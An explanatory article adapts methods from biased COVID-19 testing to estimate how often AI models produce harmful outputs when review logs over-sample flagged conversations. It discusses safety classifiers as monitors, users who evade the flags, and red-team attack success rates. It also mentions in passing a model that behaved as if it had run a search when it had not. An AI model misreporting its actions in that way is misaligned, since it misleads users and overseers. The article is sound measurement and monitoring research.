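# Estimating how often an AI model produces harmful outputs from logs that over-sample them: methods from biased disease testing

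## Positives, tests and populations: the counts and the rates they give

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition at a given time. Epidemiologists often have to estimate it from skewed data, because health services mostly test people who already look ill. Developers of AI models face a similar problem with harmful outputs. Suppose a developer's reviewers have confirmed a thousand conversations in which its model produced something harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon, and the developer wants to know how common such conversations are. The reviewers only saw conversations that software had flagged as suspicious or users had complained about, so the count depends on what gets flagged or reported as well as on how the model behaves.

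The estimation starts from the population size N, the number of tests T, and the number of positive results C (for "confirmed"). These counts give two rates. Positivity, C/T, is the share of tests that are positive, and the confirmed rate, C/N, is the number of positives divided by the whole population, tested or not. In the first months of COVID-19, both rates were badly off as estimates of prevalence, in opposite directions.

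### Why positivity ran high and the confirmed rate ran low

In March 2020 the United States was short of tests and rationed them. *Updated Guidance on Testing Persons for Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), from CDC, the federal public health agency, suggested giving priority to hospital patients with symptoms, other symptomatic people at high risk, and people recently exposed through contact or travel. It advised people who were mildly ill to stay at home. A chart from later that month, *Priorities for Testing Patients with Suspected COVID-19 Infection* (2020), listed people without symptoms last, as "non-priority".

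This is preferential testing, in which people with the condition are more likely to be tested than people without it. *A statistical model of COVID-19 testing in populations* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2022) uses the term for testing mainly symptomatic and hospitalised people. This can happen without anyone knowing in advance who is infected, because clinicians select people with symptoms, and infected people are more likely to have them.

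A US home-testing programme shows what this does to the two rates, because it took samples from people with and without symptoms. By the counts in *At-home sample collection is an effective strategy for diagnosis and management*, 634,791 samples contained 20,806 infections, or 3.28%. Positivity was 21.61% in the 49,357 samples from people who reported symptoms and 1.73% in the rest. Now suppose the programme had tested only people with symptoms. It would have found 10,664 infections in 49,357 tests, and anyone who read positivity as prevalence would have been more than six times too high. Dividing the same 10,664 by all 634,791 gives 1.7%, about half the right answer, because the 10,142 infections without symptoms drop out of the count. (People chose to send in these samples, so 3.28% describes the participants and not the country.)

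The arithmetic is general. Write p for the prevalence and s for the share of infected people who get a test. If the tests are accurate, the number of positives is C = N × p × s, and so:

- confirmed rate: C/N = p × s
- positivity: C/T = p × s ÷ (T/N)

Since s cannot exceed 1, the confirmed rate is lower than the prevalence unless every infected person gets tested. Positivity is higher than the prevalence whenever s is larger than T/N, meaning infected people get tested more often than people in general.

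Positivity equals prevalence when s equals T/N. *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* gives a version of this condition, in which positivity matches infection prevalence (false positives aside) when people with and without symptoms are equally likely to be tested. Testing everyone also removes the bias, as the model in *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* shows. A larger sample with the same bias gives a more precise estimate, but the derivation in *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* shows that the overestimate stays the same.

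Iceland carried out both targeted testing and population screening within a few weeks. In *Spread of SARS-CoV-2 in the Icelandic Population*, Gudbjartsson, Helgason and colleagues (2020) found the virus in 1,221 of 9,199 people (13.3%) in targeted testing, which was mainly for people with symptoms who had travelled to high-risk areas or met an infected person. In population screening, they found it in 87 of 10,797 people who accepted an open invitation (0.8%) and 13 of 2,283 who came in after a text message to a random sample (0.6%). The positive rate in targeted testing was more than twenty times the rate in the random sample.

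The confirmed rate is harder to judge in Iceland, which had 1,308 known positives by 31 March among 364,000 inhabitants. That is 0.36%, lower than the survey's 0.6%. But the survey found only thirteen positives, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 0.9%, and only a third of the people invited took part. It also left out people in quarantine, so it largely missed the infections that the authorities already knew about. The 1,308 known positives had built up over a month, while a swab survey detects only current infections.

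The gap was much wider in the United States, where there was little testing. Wu, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, reported 11 tests per 1,000 people up to 18 April 2020, and 721,245 confirmed cases, about 0.2% of the population. They estimated that 6.45 million people, or 1.9%, had been infected by then. The test and case counts give a positivity of about 20%, roughly ten times the estimated infection rate, while the confirmed rate was about a ninth of it. These multiples are uncertain because the 1.9% depends on assumptions about who got tested. The interval for total infections runs from 3 to 20 times the confirmed count, and throughout that range positivity overestimates the infection rate and the confirmed rate underestimates it.

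England allows a better check because it ran large random surveys alongside its ordinary testing. In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) compared positivity in routine tests with results from REACT, a survey that drew its participants at random from the national patient register. Across local authorities, positivity was clearly too high as an estimate of prevalence. They also warn that the size of the error may depend on testing capacity and uptake. If so, positivity can rise or fall while the number of infected people stays the same.

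### From patients to conversations

These terms apply almost directly to AI logs. A conversation corresponds to a person, a review to a test, and a flag to a symptom. A conversation is flagged when a classifier, a rule or a user's report picks it out for review. The judge, meaning the person or model that labels an output harmful or not, corresponds to the laboratory assay. Positivity becomes confirmed harmful conversations divided by conversations reviewed, and the confirmed rate becomes confirmed harmful conversations divided by all conversations. The developer wants to know the deployment rate, which is the prevalence of harmful outputs among conversations in the model's ordinary use.

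Classifier flags are about as unreliable a sign of harm as symptoms are of infection. In Iceland's population screening, 29% of the people who tested negative reported symptoms, and about 43% of those who tested positive reported none. Similarly, a classifier may flag a novelist's question about poisons and miss a dangerous answer written in bland technical language.

User reports can miss harmful content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures prevalence, defined as the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a policy. Pinterest does not rely on reports for this, partly because some users do not report content they went looking for. Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user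 reports. Underreporting is probably worse for chatbots, since someone who asked for weapon instructions and got them has little reason to complain, and usually nobody else is in the conversation.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because a developer sets the threshold of its own classifier, whereas doctors don't decide which symptoms a virus causes. If the developer lowers the threshold, more conversations go to review. Most of the added conversations are less suspicious than the earlier ones, so positivity will normally drop immediately even though the model hasn't changed.

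Published figures often lack the denominators for either rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, but does not give the total number of accounts or reviews alongside that figure. Some of the bans were for reasons other than harmful conversations, such as use from unsupported regions. An outsider cannot tell from that figure whether misuse is common or rare, or whether a change between half-years reflects more misuse, more users or more enforcement.

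### Flagged conversations and red-team attacks

Developers keep two kinds of log that are rich in harmful outputs, and analysts should not pool them. One kind contains flagged conversations, which are a skewed sample of all the real conversations in a given month. An analyst who knows enough about how those conversations were flagged may be able to correct for the skew.

A red-team log records deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful outputs, and their results. It is usually summarized by the attack success rate, which is successful attempts divided by attempts, under stated definitions of both. Testers write the attacks themselves, so the attempts are not even a biased sample of ordinary use, and they have no corresponding population size N. The success rate therefore differs from positivity, although the two look similar. If a tester finds a trick that works and then tries fifty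 variants of it, the success rate goes up even though nothing has changed for ordinary users. The closest medical equivalent is a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a virus. Such a trial can show that infection is possible and at what dose, but not how many people outside the trial are ill.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that much of developers' pre-release testing may poorly reflect how models behave in deployment. Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so the prompts come from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". The researchers instead drew a uniform sample of real conversations, had the new model write the next reply in each, and counted the bad replies.

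They also describe a test set that falls between the two kinds of log. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real users in ordinary use, but the set includes only prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so the failure rate on it is not a deployment rate either.

Red-teaming is still useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes targeted tests as the better tool for rare, severe harms. These tests check whether a failure can happen at all, rather than how often it does.

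Records of testing mix easily with records of ordinary use when testers work on the same systems as everyone else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a press account of a risk report by Anthropic, describes one case. The company had a model search some 133 million exchanges that contractors had generated without the usual blocking filters, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts for harmful biological content. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A rate based on all 1,197 would have measured mostly the activity of Anthropic's staff and red-teamers.

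### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented developer. In one month, its model has N = 10,000,000 conversations in ordinary use, excluding red-team traffic. Classifiers, rules and user reports flag 20,000 of them. Reviewers read every flagged conversation, so T = 20,000, and confirm C = 1,000 as harmful. This gives two candidate estimates of how often conversations are harmful, which differ by a factor of 500: positivity is C/T = 1,000/20,000, or 5%, and the confirmed rate is C/N = 1,000/10,000,000, or 0.01%.

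In this made-up example, 5,000 conversations were harmful, but the developer does not know this. The deployment rate is 0.05%, or 50 per 100,000. Real rates can be of this order. Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic for one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Two simplifications hold for now: reviewers see each conversation at most once, and the judge is never wrong. The full picture is then:

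| | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 19,000 | 9,976,000 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 9,980,000 | 10,000,000 |

Reviewers saw 20% of the harmful conversations and 0.19% of the harmless ones, so the testing was strongly preferential. In the formulas above, s is 0.2 and T/N is 0.002. The confirmed rate is 0.05% × 0.2 = 0.01%, which is five times too low, and positivity is 0.01% ÷ 0.002 = 5%, which is a hundred times too high. The developer can fill in the "Reviewed" column and the bottom row of this table, but doesn't know how many of the 9,980,000 unreviewed conversations are harmful.

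## What the three counts alone can establish

The developer in the example is missing one number, the share of unreviewed conversations that are harmful. Call it q. Adding up the harmful conversations in both columns of the table and dividing by N gives the prevalence:

p = (C/T) × (T/N) + q × (1 − T/N) = C/N + q × (1 − T/N)

This is the law of total probability: the overall rate is the average of the rates in the reviewed and unreviewed groups, weighted by their sizes. Since q is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. If q is 0, the prevalence is C/N, the confirmed rate. If q is 1, the prevalence is 1 − (T − C)/N, the share of all conversations that reviewers did not clear. In the example, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.01% to 99.81%.

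Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this reasoning to the first wave of the pandemic. In their approach, called partial identification, the analyst starts from assumptions weak enough to be credible and reports every value consistent with the data and those assumptions, rather than a single estimate.

Such a range differs from a confidence interval, which narrows as the sample grows. Sampling error in the example is small, with positivity between about 4.7% and 5.3%. The range is wide because 99.8% of the conversations have no label, and its width is exactly that share, 1 − T/N. Reviewers would have to read nine million of the ten million conversations to narrow it to ten percentage points.

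### Testing monotonicity

A harm rate of 99.81% across conversations is implausible, since flags are presumably related to harm. Manski and Molinari make a weak assumption of this kind, that infection is no more common among untested people than among tested people, which they call testing monotonicity. This was hard to dispute in early 2020, when people usually needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test.

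In symbols, q is at most C/T. Putting that into the equation gives p ≤ C/N + (C/T) × (1 − T/N), and the right-hand side simplifies to C/T. Positivity is a bad estimate of prevalence, but under this assumption it is a valid upper bound. The range in the example shrinks to between 0.01% and 5%, or between 1,000 and 500,000 harmful conversations. The true number, 5,000, is close to the bottom. (The argument only works if the tested cases belong to the population in question, so it doesn't turn a red-team attack success rate into an upper bound on the deployment rate.)

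The upper bound is always N/T times the lower bound, so the range is narrow only if reviewers see a large share of the conversations.

Suppose the developer publishes N and C but not T. The lower bound, C/N, still holds, but the upper bound, C/T, could be as high as 100%, because T might be only 1,000, with every reviewed conversation harmful. Reviewers might also have read all ten million conversations, in which case the prevalence is exactly 0.01%. Learning that T was 20,000 would rule out any prevalence above 5%, and learning that it was a million would rule out anything above 0.1%. If N is also missing, as with Anthropic's count of banned accounts, there is no useful lower bound either.

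T also has to count the people or conversations tested, not the tests. New York's figures counted a person twice if they took tests on two days. Manski and Molinari point out in the journal version of their paper that this makes the upper bound too low. If the developer's 20,000 reviews covered only 15,000 different conversations, because reviewers read some of them twice, the upper bound should be 1,000/15,000, or 6.7%.

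### Illinois, New York and Italy in April 2020

By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%. Manski and Molinari calculated ranges for the share of people in each place who had caught the virus by then. With no assumption about the untested, the ranges would have been more than 98 percentage points wide. Assuming testing monotonicity narrowed them to 0.1–51.7% in Illinois, 0.8–64.5% in New York and 0.3–51.0% in Italy.

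These upper bounds are well above positivity, which was 19.5% in Illinois, 40.8% in New York and 18.4% in Italy, because they allow for false negatives. Manski and Molinari treated every positive result as correct, because experts thought false positives were very unlikely. The tests also missed an unknown share of infections, so Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were infected. At the top of that range, the infection rate among tested people is positivity plus 0.4 × (1 − positivity). For Illinois this is 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805 = 0.517, which under monotonicity is also the upper bound for untested people. The lower bounds rise slightly too, in New York from 0.7% to 0.8%, because at least a tenth of the negatives count as infections.

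In Illinois and Italy, this allowance adds more to the upper bound than the positive tests do. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, points out that it keeps the upper bound at 40% or more even if every test is negative. The allowance also implies implausibly bad tests. If 10% of tests are positive, it means the tests detected only 22% to 53% of the infections among the people tested.

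Stoye puts the limits on sensitivity instead, and assumes that the tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections. The medical literature has more to offer on sensitivity than on the share of negative results that are wrong, which depends on how common the infection is. The upper bound is then positivity divided by 0.7, about half of what Manski and Molinari found for Illinois and Italy:

| 6 April 2020 | Tested | Positivity | Manski and Molinari | Stoye |
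|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

The choice would matter for the developer too if its judge made mistakes. Assuming that 10% to 40% of the cleared conversations are harmful raises the upper bound from 5% to 43%, while assuming that reviewers catch at least 70% of the harmful conversations they read raises it only to 7.1%.

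Both methods assume that every positive result is correct, which may be unsafe when the judge is a language model. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers labels from repeated prompts or from several models, whose errors may be correlated. It shows that without outside information on the labels' accuracy, the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 100%. In that case the developer no longer has even the lower bound.

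### The argument over wide bounds

Manski and Molinari defend wide ranges like 0.1% to 51.7% against the complaint that they are useless. They argue that narrower answers rest on assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. Published estimates of the infection rate differed because their assumptions differed, and no set of assumptions had won general agreement. Analysts often try several strong assumptions in turn, but this is not much help if none of them is realistic.

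Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, calls unsupported precision "incredible certitude" and worries that governments will choose policies that are ideal under a model's assumptions but poor in reality. The paper also describes how the US Food and Drug Administration needed to know the share of people previously infected to judge how far to trust an antibody test. The agency assumed 5%, while saying it did not know the true figure.

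Even wide bounds can settle some questions. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died by 6 April. Manski and Molinari's lower bound on infections implies that the virus had killed at most 8.6% of everyone infected, so the 12.5% figure was too high for that group. Stoye's upper bound on infections, based on data up to 24 April, implies that at least 0.26% of infected Italians had died. Stoye considers this clearly worse than flu, contrary to speculation at the time that COVID-19 was about as deadly. Manski and Molinari's approach gives a minimum of 0.10%, which is too low to rule out a death rate similar to flu's.

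For the developer, too, whether the three counts are enough depends on the question. If it promised to keep harmful conversations below 5 per 100,000, the lower bound of 10 per 100,000 shows that it broke the promise. If it promised to stay below 100 per 100,000, it has kept the promise, since the true rate is 50, but it cannot show this from the three counts.

Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, note that Manski and Molinari need only a weak assumption but get wide bounds. Benatia and colleagues want figures to help governments decide when to act and where to send scarce staff and equipment. The bounds are of little use for this because the ranges for Illinois and New York overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from them which state had more infections. By making assumptions about how selection changes as testing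 expands, Benatia and colleagues estimate infection rates of 2.6% for Illinois and 7.5% for New York on 7 April, with 95% intervals of 1.2% to 5.3% and 3.3% to 17.1%.

Both estimates fall inside Manski and Molinari's bounds, so the two papers are compatible. The dispute is about whether the extra precision is real. Benatia and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals would be wider if they allowed for their statistical model being wrong. This caveat is important because most of the narrowing comes from that model.

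More testing of the same kind would not have quickly narrowed the range. Between 6 and 24 April, Illinois tripled the share of its population it had tested, but the range Manski reports for 24 April, 0.4% to 52.5%, is no narrower than the one for 6 April.

### Adding outside information

Testing monotonicity allows for random testing, which is too cautious if we know that tests go mostly to the sick. Stoye therefore also tries minimum values for the selection odds ratio, the odds of being tested if infected divided by the odds if not. Testing monotonicity amounts to a minimum of 1. A minimum of 2 lowers the Illinois upper bound for 6 April from 27.9% to 16.2%, and a minimum of 5 lowers it to 8.9%. But the minimum needs to be justified, and Stoye accepts that the tighter bounds are less credible.

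The lower bound can rise too. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had guessed that 25% to 50% of infected people had no symptoms. If only people with symptoms could get a test, testing reached at most 75% of infections, which raises the lower bound by a third. Manski and Molinari raise New York's lower bound from 0.8% to 1.1% in this way, but only as an illustration, since Fauci had said that there was no data behind the guess yet. A developer with good evidence that at least a quarter of harmful conversations never trigger a flag could likewise raise its lower bound from 0.01% to 0.013%.

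A more promising idea is to find a group that is tested heavily for an unrelated reason. *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?* (Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues, 2022) uses people in Indiana hospitals for reasons such as childbirth, car accidents and appendicitis. Hospitals tested 25% to 40% of these patients in most weeks, while at most about 3% of the general population took a test in any week. Because so many patients were tested, the upper bound on prevalence among them is only about three or four times the lower bound.

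To apply the result to the whole state, Sacks and colleagues assume that these patients were at least as likely to be infected as everyone else. For the week of 12 June 2020, testing monotonicity alone implied that between 0.05% and 4.5% of Indiana's population had an active infection, and the hospital data lowered the upper bound to 2.2%. Under the stronger assumption that the patients were exactly as likely to be infected as everyone else, the lower bound rises to 0.7%. They checked the weaker assumption against a random-sample survey of the state, whose estimates fell within the bounds. The bounds were also similar for patients admitted for different reasons.

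AI developers may have comparable groups of conversations, such as those that staff read while looking into billing errors or crashes. But developers would have to argue that harm is at least as common in those conversations as elsewhere, which would be difficult because people who misuse a model probably avoid contacting customer support.

### When testing monotonicity fails for flagged conversations

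Testing monotonicity is an assumption about groups, not individuals. Sacks and colleagues give the example of people who suspect they are infected and avoid a test out of dread. The assumption still holds if they don't outweigh the people who seek a test because they feel ill.

The assumption can likewise hold even if some harmful users evade the flags. It fails only if harm is more common among unflagged conversations than among flagged ones. With positivity at 5%, that would take more than 499,000 harmful conversations among the unreviewed ones, and the example has 4,000. The assumption therefore has a lot of room for error when all harms are taken together.

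That margin disappears if evasion is almost complete. Suppose all 5,000 harmful conversations came from people who had worked out what the classifiers react to, and reviewers found only four harmful conversations among the 20,000 flagged. Positivity would be 0.02%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that at most 2,000 conversations were harmful.

The assumption can also fail for one kind of harm while holding for the total. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful conversations involve a new kind of harm that the developer has no classifier for. If the existing flags are unrelated to it, reviewers can expect to find about two such conversations in 20,000, and could easily find none. Positivity for the new harm would then be zero, and so would the upper bound. Developers should be particularly wary of this calculation for harms they have only just thought of.

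Flagged conversations can even be less likely than unflagged ones to contain harmful outputs. If a developer trains its model to refuse the requests its classifiers are built to detect, or cuts off the reply whenever a classifier fires, the flagged conversations will mostly contain refusals and blocked replies. The remaining harmful outputs will tend to come from requests nobody anticipated.

Flags based only on the user's prompt are also less reliable because the same prompt can be dangerous with one model and safe with another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers the responses of seven models to 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, exactly one did to 159, and all seven did to only 18. On 43 prompts, all three models in the Gemma family failed and no others did. Rules that a developer wrote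 for one model may therefore pick out the wrong conversations when it releases the next. This makes flags less informative, but flagged conversations may still be harmful more often than unflagged ones, so positivity may remain a valid upper bound, though by a smaller margin.

The direction probably did reverse in one case of COVID-19 testing. In December 2020, Austria offered its whole population rapid tests to find undetected infections, and asked people with symptoms and people in quarantine to stay away. Ziegler (2020), in *How many people are infected?*, uses the results to bound the prevalence. In the city of Graz, about 21% of people took part and 0.9% of them tested positive. Testing monotonicity would have capped the prevalence at 1.68%, after allowing for test errors. But Ziegler thinks it more credible that infection was at least as common among the people who stayed away. That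 assumption gives a lower bound of 0.49% but leaves the upper bound at 79.7%, the same as with no assumption at all.

Ziegler gets a useful upper bound by limiting how much infection rates could differ between the tested and the untested. If the untested were at most twice as likely to be infected as the tested, the prevalence in Graz was between 0.49% and 3.01%. A developer that suspects evasion could set a similar limit. In the running example, allowing harm to be up to twice as common in unflagged conversations as in flagged ones would double the upper bound to about 10%.

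Selection can also run in both directions at once. Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Selection bias in voluntary random testing*, studied an antibody survey that invited 882 random Chicago households and offered them nothing, $100 or $500 to take part. They tested several corrections on a ten-point index of neighbourhood COVID-19 risk, which they knew for every invited household. The index averaged 5.3 across all the households and 4.3 among those that took part. Bounds that assumed nothing about the non-participants ran from 1.5 to 9.2, which is very wide but includes the true average. Three methods with stronger assumptions all missed it, including one that assumed only that risk moves in a single direction as households become more reluctant to take part.

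Dutz and colleagues' suggested explanation is that households stayed out for different reasons. Those that took part only for the large payment tended to live in riskier neighbourhoods, while those that joined after a reminder, and had perhaps missed the invitation, tended to live in safer ones. Unflagged conversations are probably mixed in a similar way. Nearly all are harmless and contain nothing for a classifier to flag, but some went unflagged because a user took care to avoid the flags. The three counts don't show how many, so the developer would have to read some unflagged conversations to find out.

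## Correcting for how strongly harmful cases are selected

Stoye tightened the bounds by assuming a minimum for the selection odds ratio. A developer that knew the exact ratio could combine it with N, T and C to calculate the prevalence instead of bounding it.

For conversations, the selection odds ratio (OR) is the odds that reviewers read a harmful conversation divided by the odds that they read a harmless one. Odds here are the number read divided by the number not read. Write M for the number of harmful conversations that reviewers missed. They read C harmful conversations and missed M, so the odds are C/M. They also read T − C harmless conversations and left N − T − M harmless ones unread. So

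OR = (C/M) ÷ ((T − C)/(N − T − M))

Cross-multiplying gives OR × M × (T − C) = C × (N − T − M), and moving the terms with M to one side gives

M = C(N − T) / (C + (T − C) × OR)

The prevalence is then (C + M)/N. In the running example, the odds are 1,000/4,000 for harmful conversations and 19,000/9,976,000 for harmless ones, which makes the OR about 131. The developer doesn't know this. Depending on the value it assumed, it would reach very different conclusions from the same counts:

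| Assumed OR | Missed (M) | All harmful (C + M) | Prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 499,000 | 500,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 26,194 | 27,194 | 0.27% |
| 131 | 4,008 | 5,008 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 525 | 1,525 | 0.015% |

All four rows fit the three counts exactly because they differ only in what the unread conversations contain. The estimate equals positivity when flags are unrelated to harm, and falls towards the confirmed rate as the OR grows.

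The OR doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Over most of this range, doubling it roughly halves the number of missed conversations. The developer would estimate about 9,000 harmful conversations if its value were half the true one, and about 3,000 if it were double. Both estimates would be wrong, but they span a much narrower range than the bounds from the counts alone, which ran from 1,000 to 500,000.

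Some papers use a ratio of probabilities instead of odds, among them Benatia and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues. In the example, reviewers read 20% of the harmful conversations and 0.19% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 105. By Bayes' rule, this is also the odds of harm among reviewed conversations divided by the odds of harm among all conversations. If B is this ratio and P is positivity, Böttcher and colleagues' formula (leaving out test errors) becomes

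p = P / (P + B × (1 − P))

With P = 5% and B = 105, this gives 0.05%. An outsider could use this version without knowing N. But the two ratios are not interchangeable, and putting 105 into the formula for M would give 0.06%.

The ratio has to come from the population the developer wants to measure. Suppose the developer instead took it from tests in which its classifier caught 90% of harmful examples and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. The OR would be about 4,500 and the estimated prevalence 0.011%, less than a quarter of the true value. The test examples were probably easier to catch than real users' harmful conversations, only 20% of which were flagged.

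### Learning the ratio from England's random survey

Nicholson and colleagues estimated the selection odds ratio from REACT, the random survey that had shown that the positivity rate in England's routine tests was too high. They then used the ratio to correct the results of the routine tests, which were much more numerous.

They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Infection causes symptoms, and symptoms lead people to get tested. Other factors, such as socioeconomic status, can affect both infection risk and access to testing. In a random survey, the arrow from symptoms to testing disappears because the organisers choose whom to invite without knowing who has symptoms. A weaker link remains because some people decline, possibly for reasons related to their health.

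Although the diagram contains several routes by which infected people end up with more tests, the method does not measure each route. It combines them in one number, δ, the natural logarithm of the OR. A δ of 0 means no preference for infected people, and a δ of 3 means an OR of about 20. (In the running example, δ is 4.9.)

The model has two testing rates, one for infected people and one for everyone else. The second is easy to estimate when infection is rare. Nearly everyone is uninfected, so it is close to the number of negative tests divided by the population, (T − C)/N. That leaves δ, which Nicholson and colleagues estimated as follows:

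1. For each of nine English regions, they estimated prevalence from REACT alone in the weeks when the survey was running.
2. They worked out which values of δ would turn that prevalence into the region's actual counts of positive and negative routine tests. This gave a best estimate of δ for each week, with a margin of error.
3. They smoothed δ over time, on the assumption that it does not jump much from one week to the next. Weeks without a survey borrow their δ from neighbouring weeks and get a wider margin of error.
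4. They applied the region's δ to the routine test counts of each local authority within it. They averaged over the plausible values of δ instead of using only the best one, so that the uncertainty carried through to the local estimate.

The method is most useful in its last step, because REACT was too small to give good local figures. In the three rounds between November 2020 and February 2021, it tested between 248 and 2,387 people in each local authority. If 5 of 500 people test positive, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. Over the same rounds, each local authority had between 1,117 and 42,458 routine tests. The corrected estimates therefore had consistently narrower intervals than REACT's local results, and they agreed with those results.

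To check for bias, Nicholson and colleagues gave the model only REACT's regional totals and compared its local estimates with REACT's local results. Across five rounds, the average difference ranged from −0.08 to 0.03 percentage points. This is a little less impressive because the regional totals came from the same survey rounds as the local results, so the model was almost bound to get the average about right.

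In a harder test, Nicholson and colleagues left out the January 2021 round, so the estimate of δ had to cover a gap of about nine weeks, from early December to early February. The local estimates became less precise, but their average bias was only 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.03. So in this period at least, an estimate of δ stayed usable for some weeks. The results also remained accurate with a single national δ instead of nine regional ones.

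### When the ratio varies within a region

The method assumes that δ is the same in every local authority in a region. Nicholson and colleagues list this as their first caveat, but defend it by noting that δ varied relatively little between regions. This evidence is indirect, because δ could still vary between local authorities within a region.

Suppose a region consists of two towns of 100,000 people each, and 1% of people in both are infected. In both towns, 1% of uninfected people get a test. The OR is 20 in the first town but only 10 in the second, perhaps because more people there would lose pay if they tested positive. The first town records 168 positives and the second 92. A survey of the whole region would suggest an OR of about 15. Using that OR for each town would give prevalence estimates of 1.3% in the first and 0.7% in the second, instead of 1%.

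The average of the two estimates is still right, so a check on average bias would not catch the mistake. Comparing each town's estimate with the survey would not help much, because with 500 swabs per town, both wrong estimates would lie well inside the survey's interval. Nicholson and colleagues' validation is therefore good evidence that the method works on average, but weaker evidence that it works in any one place.

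The calibration sample must also come from the same population as the biased tests. Böttcher and colleagues give an example where it did not. A study of randomly sampled households in Gangelt, a German municipality, found that 15.5% of people had been infected. At around the same time, about 10% of tests were positive across the whole state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Böttcher and colleagues say Gangelt was probably a hotspot, so comparing the two figures gives the misleading result that infected people were only 0.6 times as likely as others to get a test. A developer would make the same kind of mistake if it audited conversations in its consumer app and applied the resulting ratio to flags from business customers.

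### Reweighting by symptom group

Sometimes the analyst knows why people got tested. If infected people get tested more only because of their symptoms, the analyst can correct for symptoms and does not need an overall OR. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* treats testing biased towards symptomatic people as equivalent to sampling from a population with extra symptomatic people added, and reweighting removes their effect.

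Let w₁ be the share of the population with symptoms and w₀ the share without. Then

p = w₁ × (positivity with symptoms) + w₀ × (positivity without symptoms)

This requires some tests in both groups and good estimates of w₁ and w₀. Within each group, infected and uninfected people must also be equally likely to get a test, so the OR must be 1 there, though it may be large overall.

*A simple correction for COVID-19 sampling bias* (Díaz-Pachón and Rao, 2020) proposed an early correction of this kind, adapted from methods for publication bias in meta-analysis. It relied on strong assumptions. According to *Correcting prevalence estimation for biased sampling with testing errors* (Zhou, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues), it assumed that everyone with symptoms was both tested and infected. For people without symptoms, it drew the infection rate at random instead of using their test results. Zhou and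 colleagues drop these assumptions and also correct for test errors.

They tried their method on Israeli Ministry of Health records covering 99,232 people tested between 22 March and 7 April 2020. They treated these people as a whole population, of whom 1,862 had symptoms by their definition. Only 8.5% had tested positive, but in one version they counted a fifth of the negative results among people without symptoms as missed infections, which set the true prevalence at 26.6%. That is implausible as a description of Israel, but the exercise only needs a population whose prevalence is known.

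From this population they took a heavily skewed sample, made up of all 1,862 people with symptoms and 621 of the 97,370 without. Positivity in the sample was 71%, since 1,641 of the people with symptoms and 122 of the others tested positive. But people with symptoms made up only 1.9% of the population. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives

0.019 × 88.1% + 0.981 × 19.6% = 20.9%

and the correction for test errors raises this to 24.8%, close to the true 26.6%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the weights.

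The estimate was much worse when the analyst had to guess the weights. In a second sample of 150 people with symptoms and 50 without, Zhou and colleagues supposed that the analyst does not know what share of the population has symptoms. The analyst knows only that this share is below the 75% in the sample and above the small fraction of the population made up by the people with symptoms already tested. They took the midpoint of that range, about 38%, and the estimate was 48.6%. With the true share of 1.9%, the same 200 tests would have given about 25%. The midpoint is reasonable if nothing else is known, but it will always be far too high when the group is rare in the population and makes up most of the sample.

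A representative poll about symptoms could supply the shares, but selection may still depend on infection among people with the same symptoms. People without symptoms often get tested because someone in their household is ill, and those people are more likely than average to be infected. Suppose that, among people without symptoms in the Israeli exercise, the infected were three times as likely to get tested as the uninfected. About half of the tests in that group would then go to infected people, instead of a quarter. Since the group has a weight of 98%, the final estimate would be about 51%, even with perfect tests and perfectly known shares.

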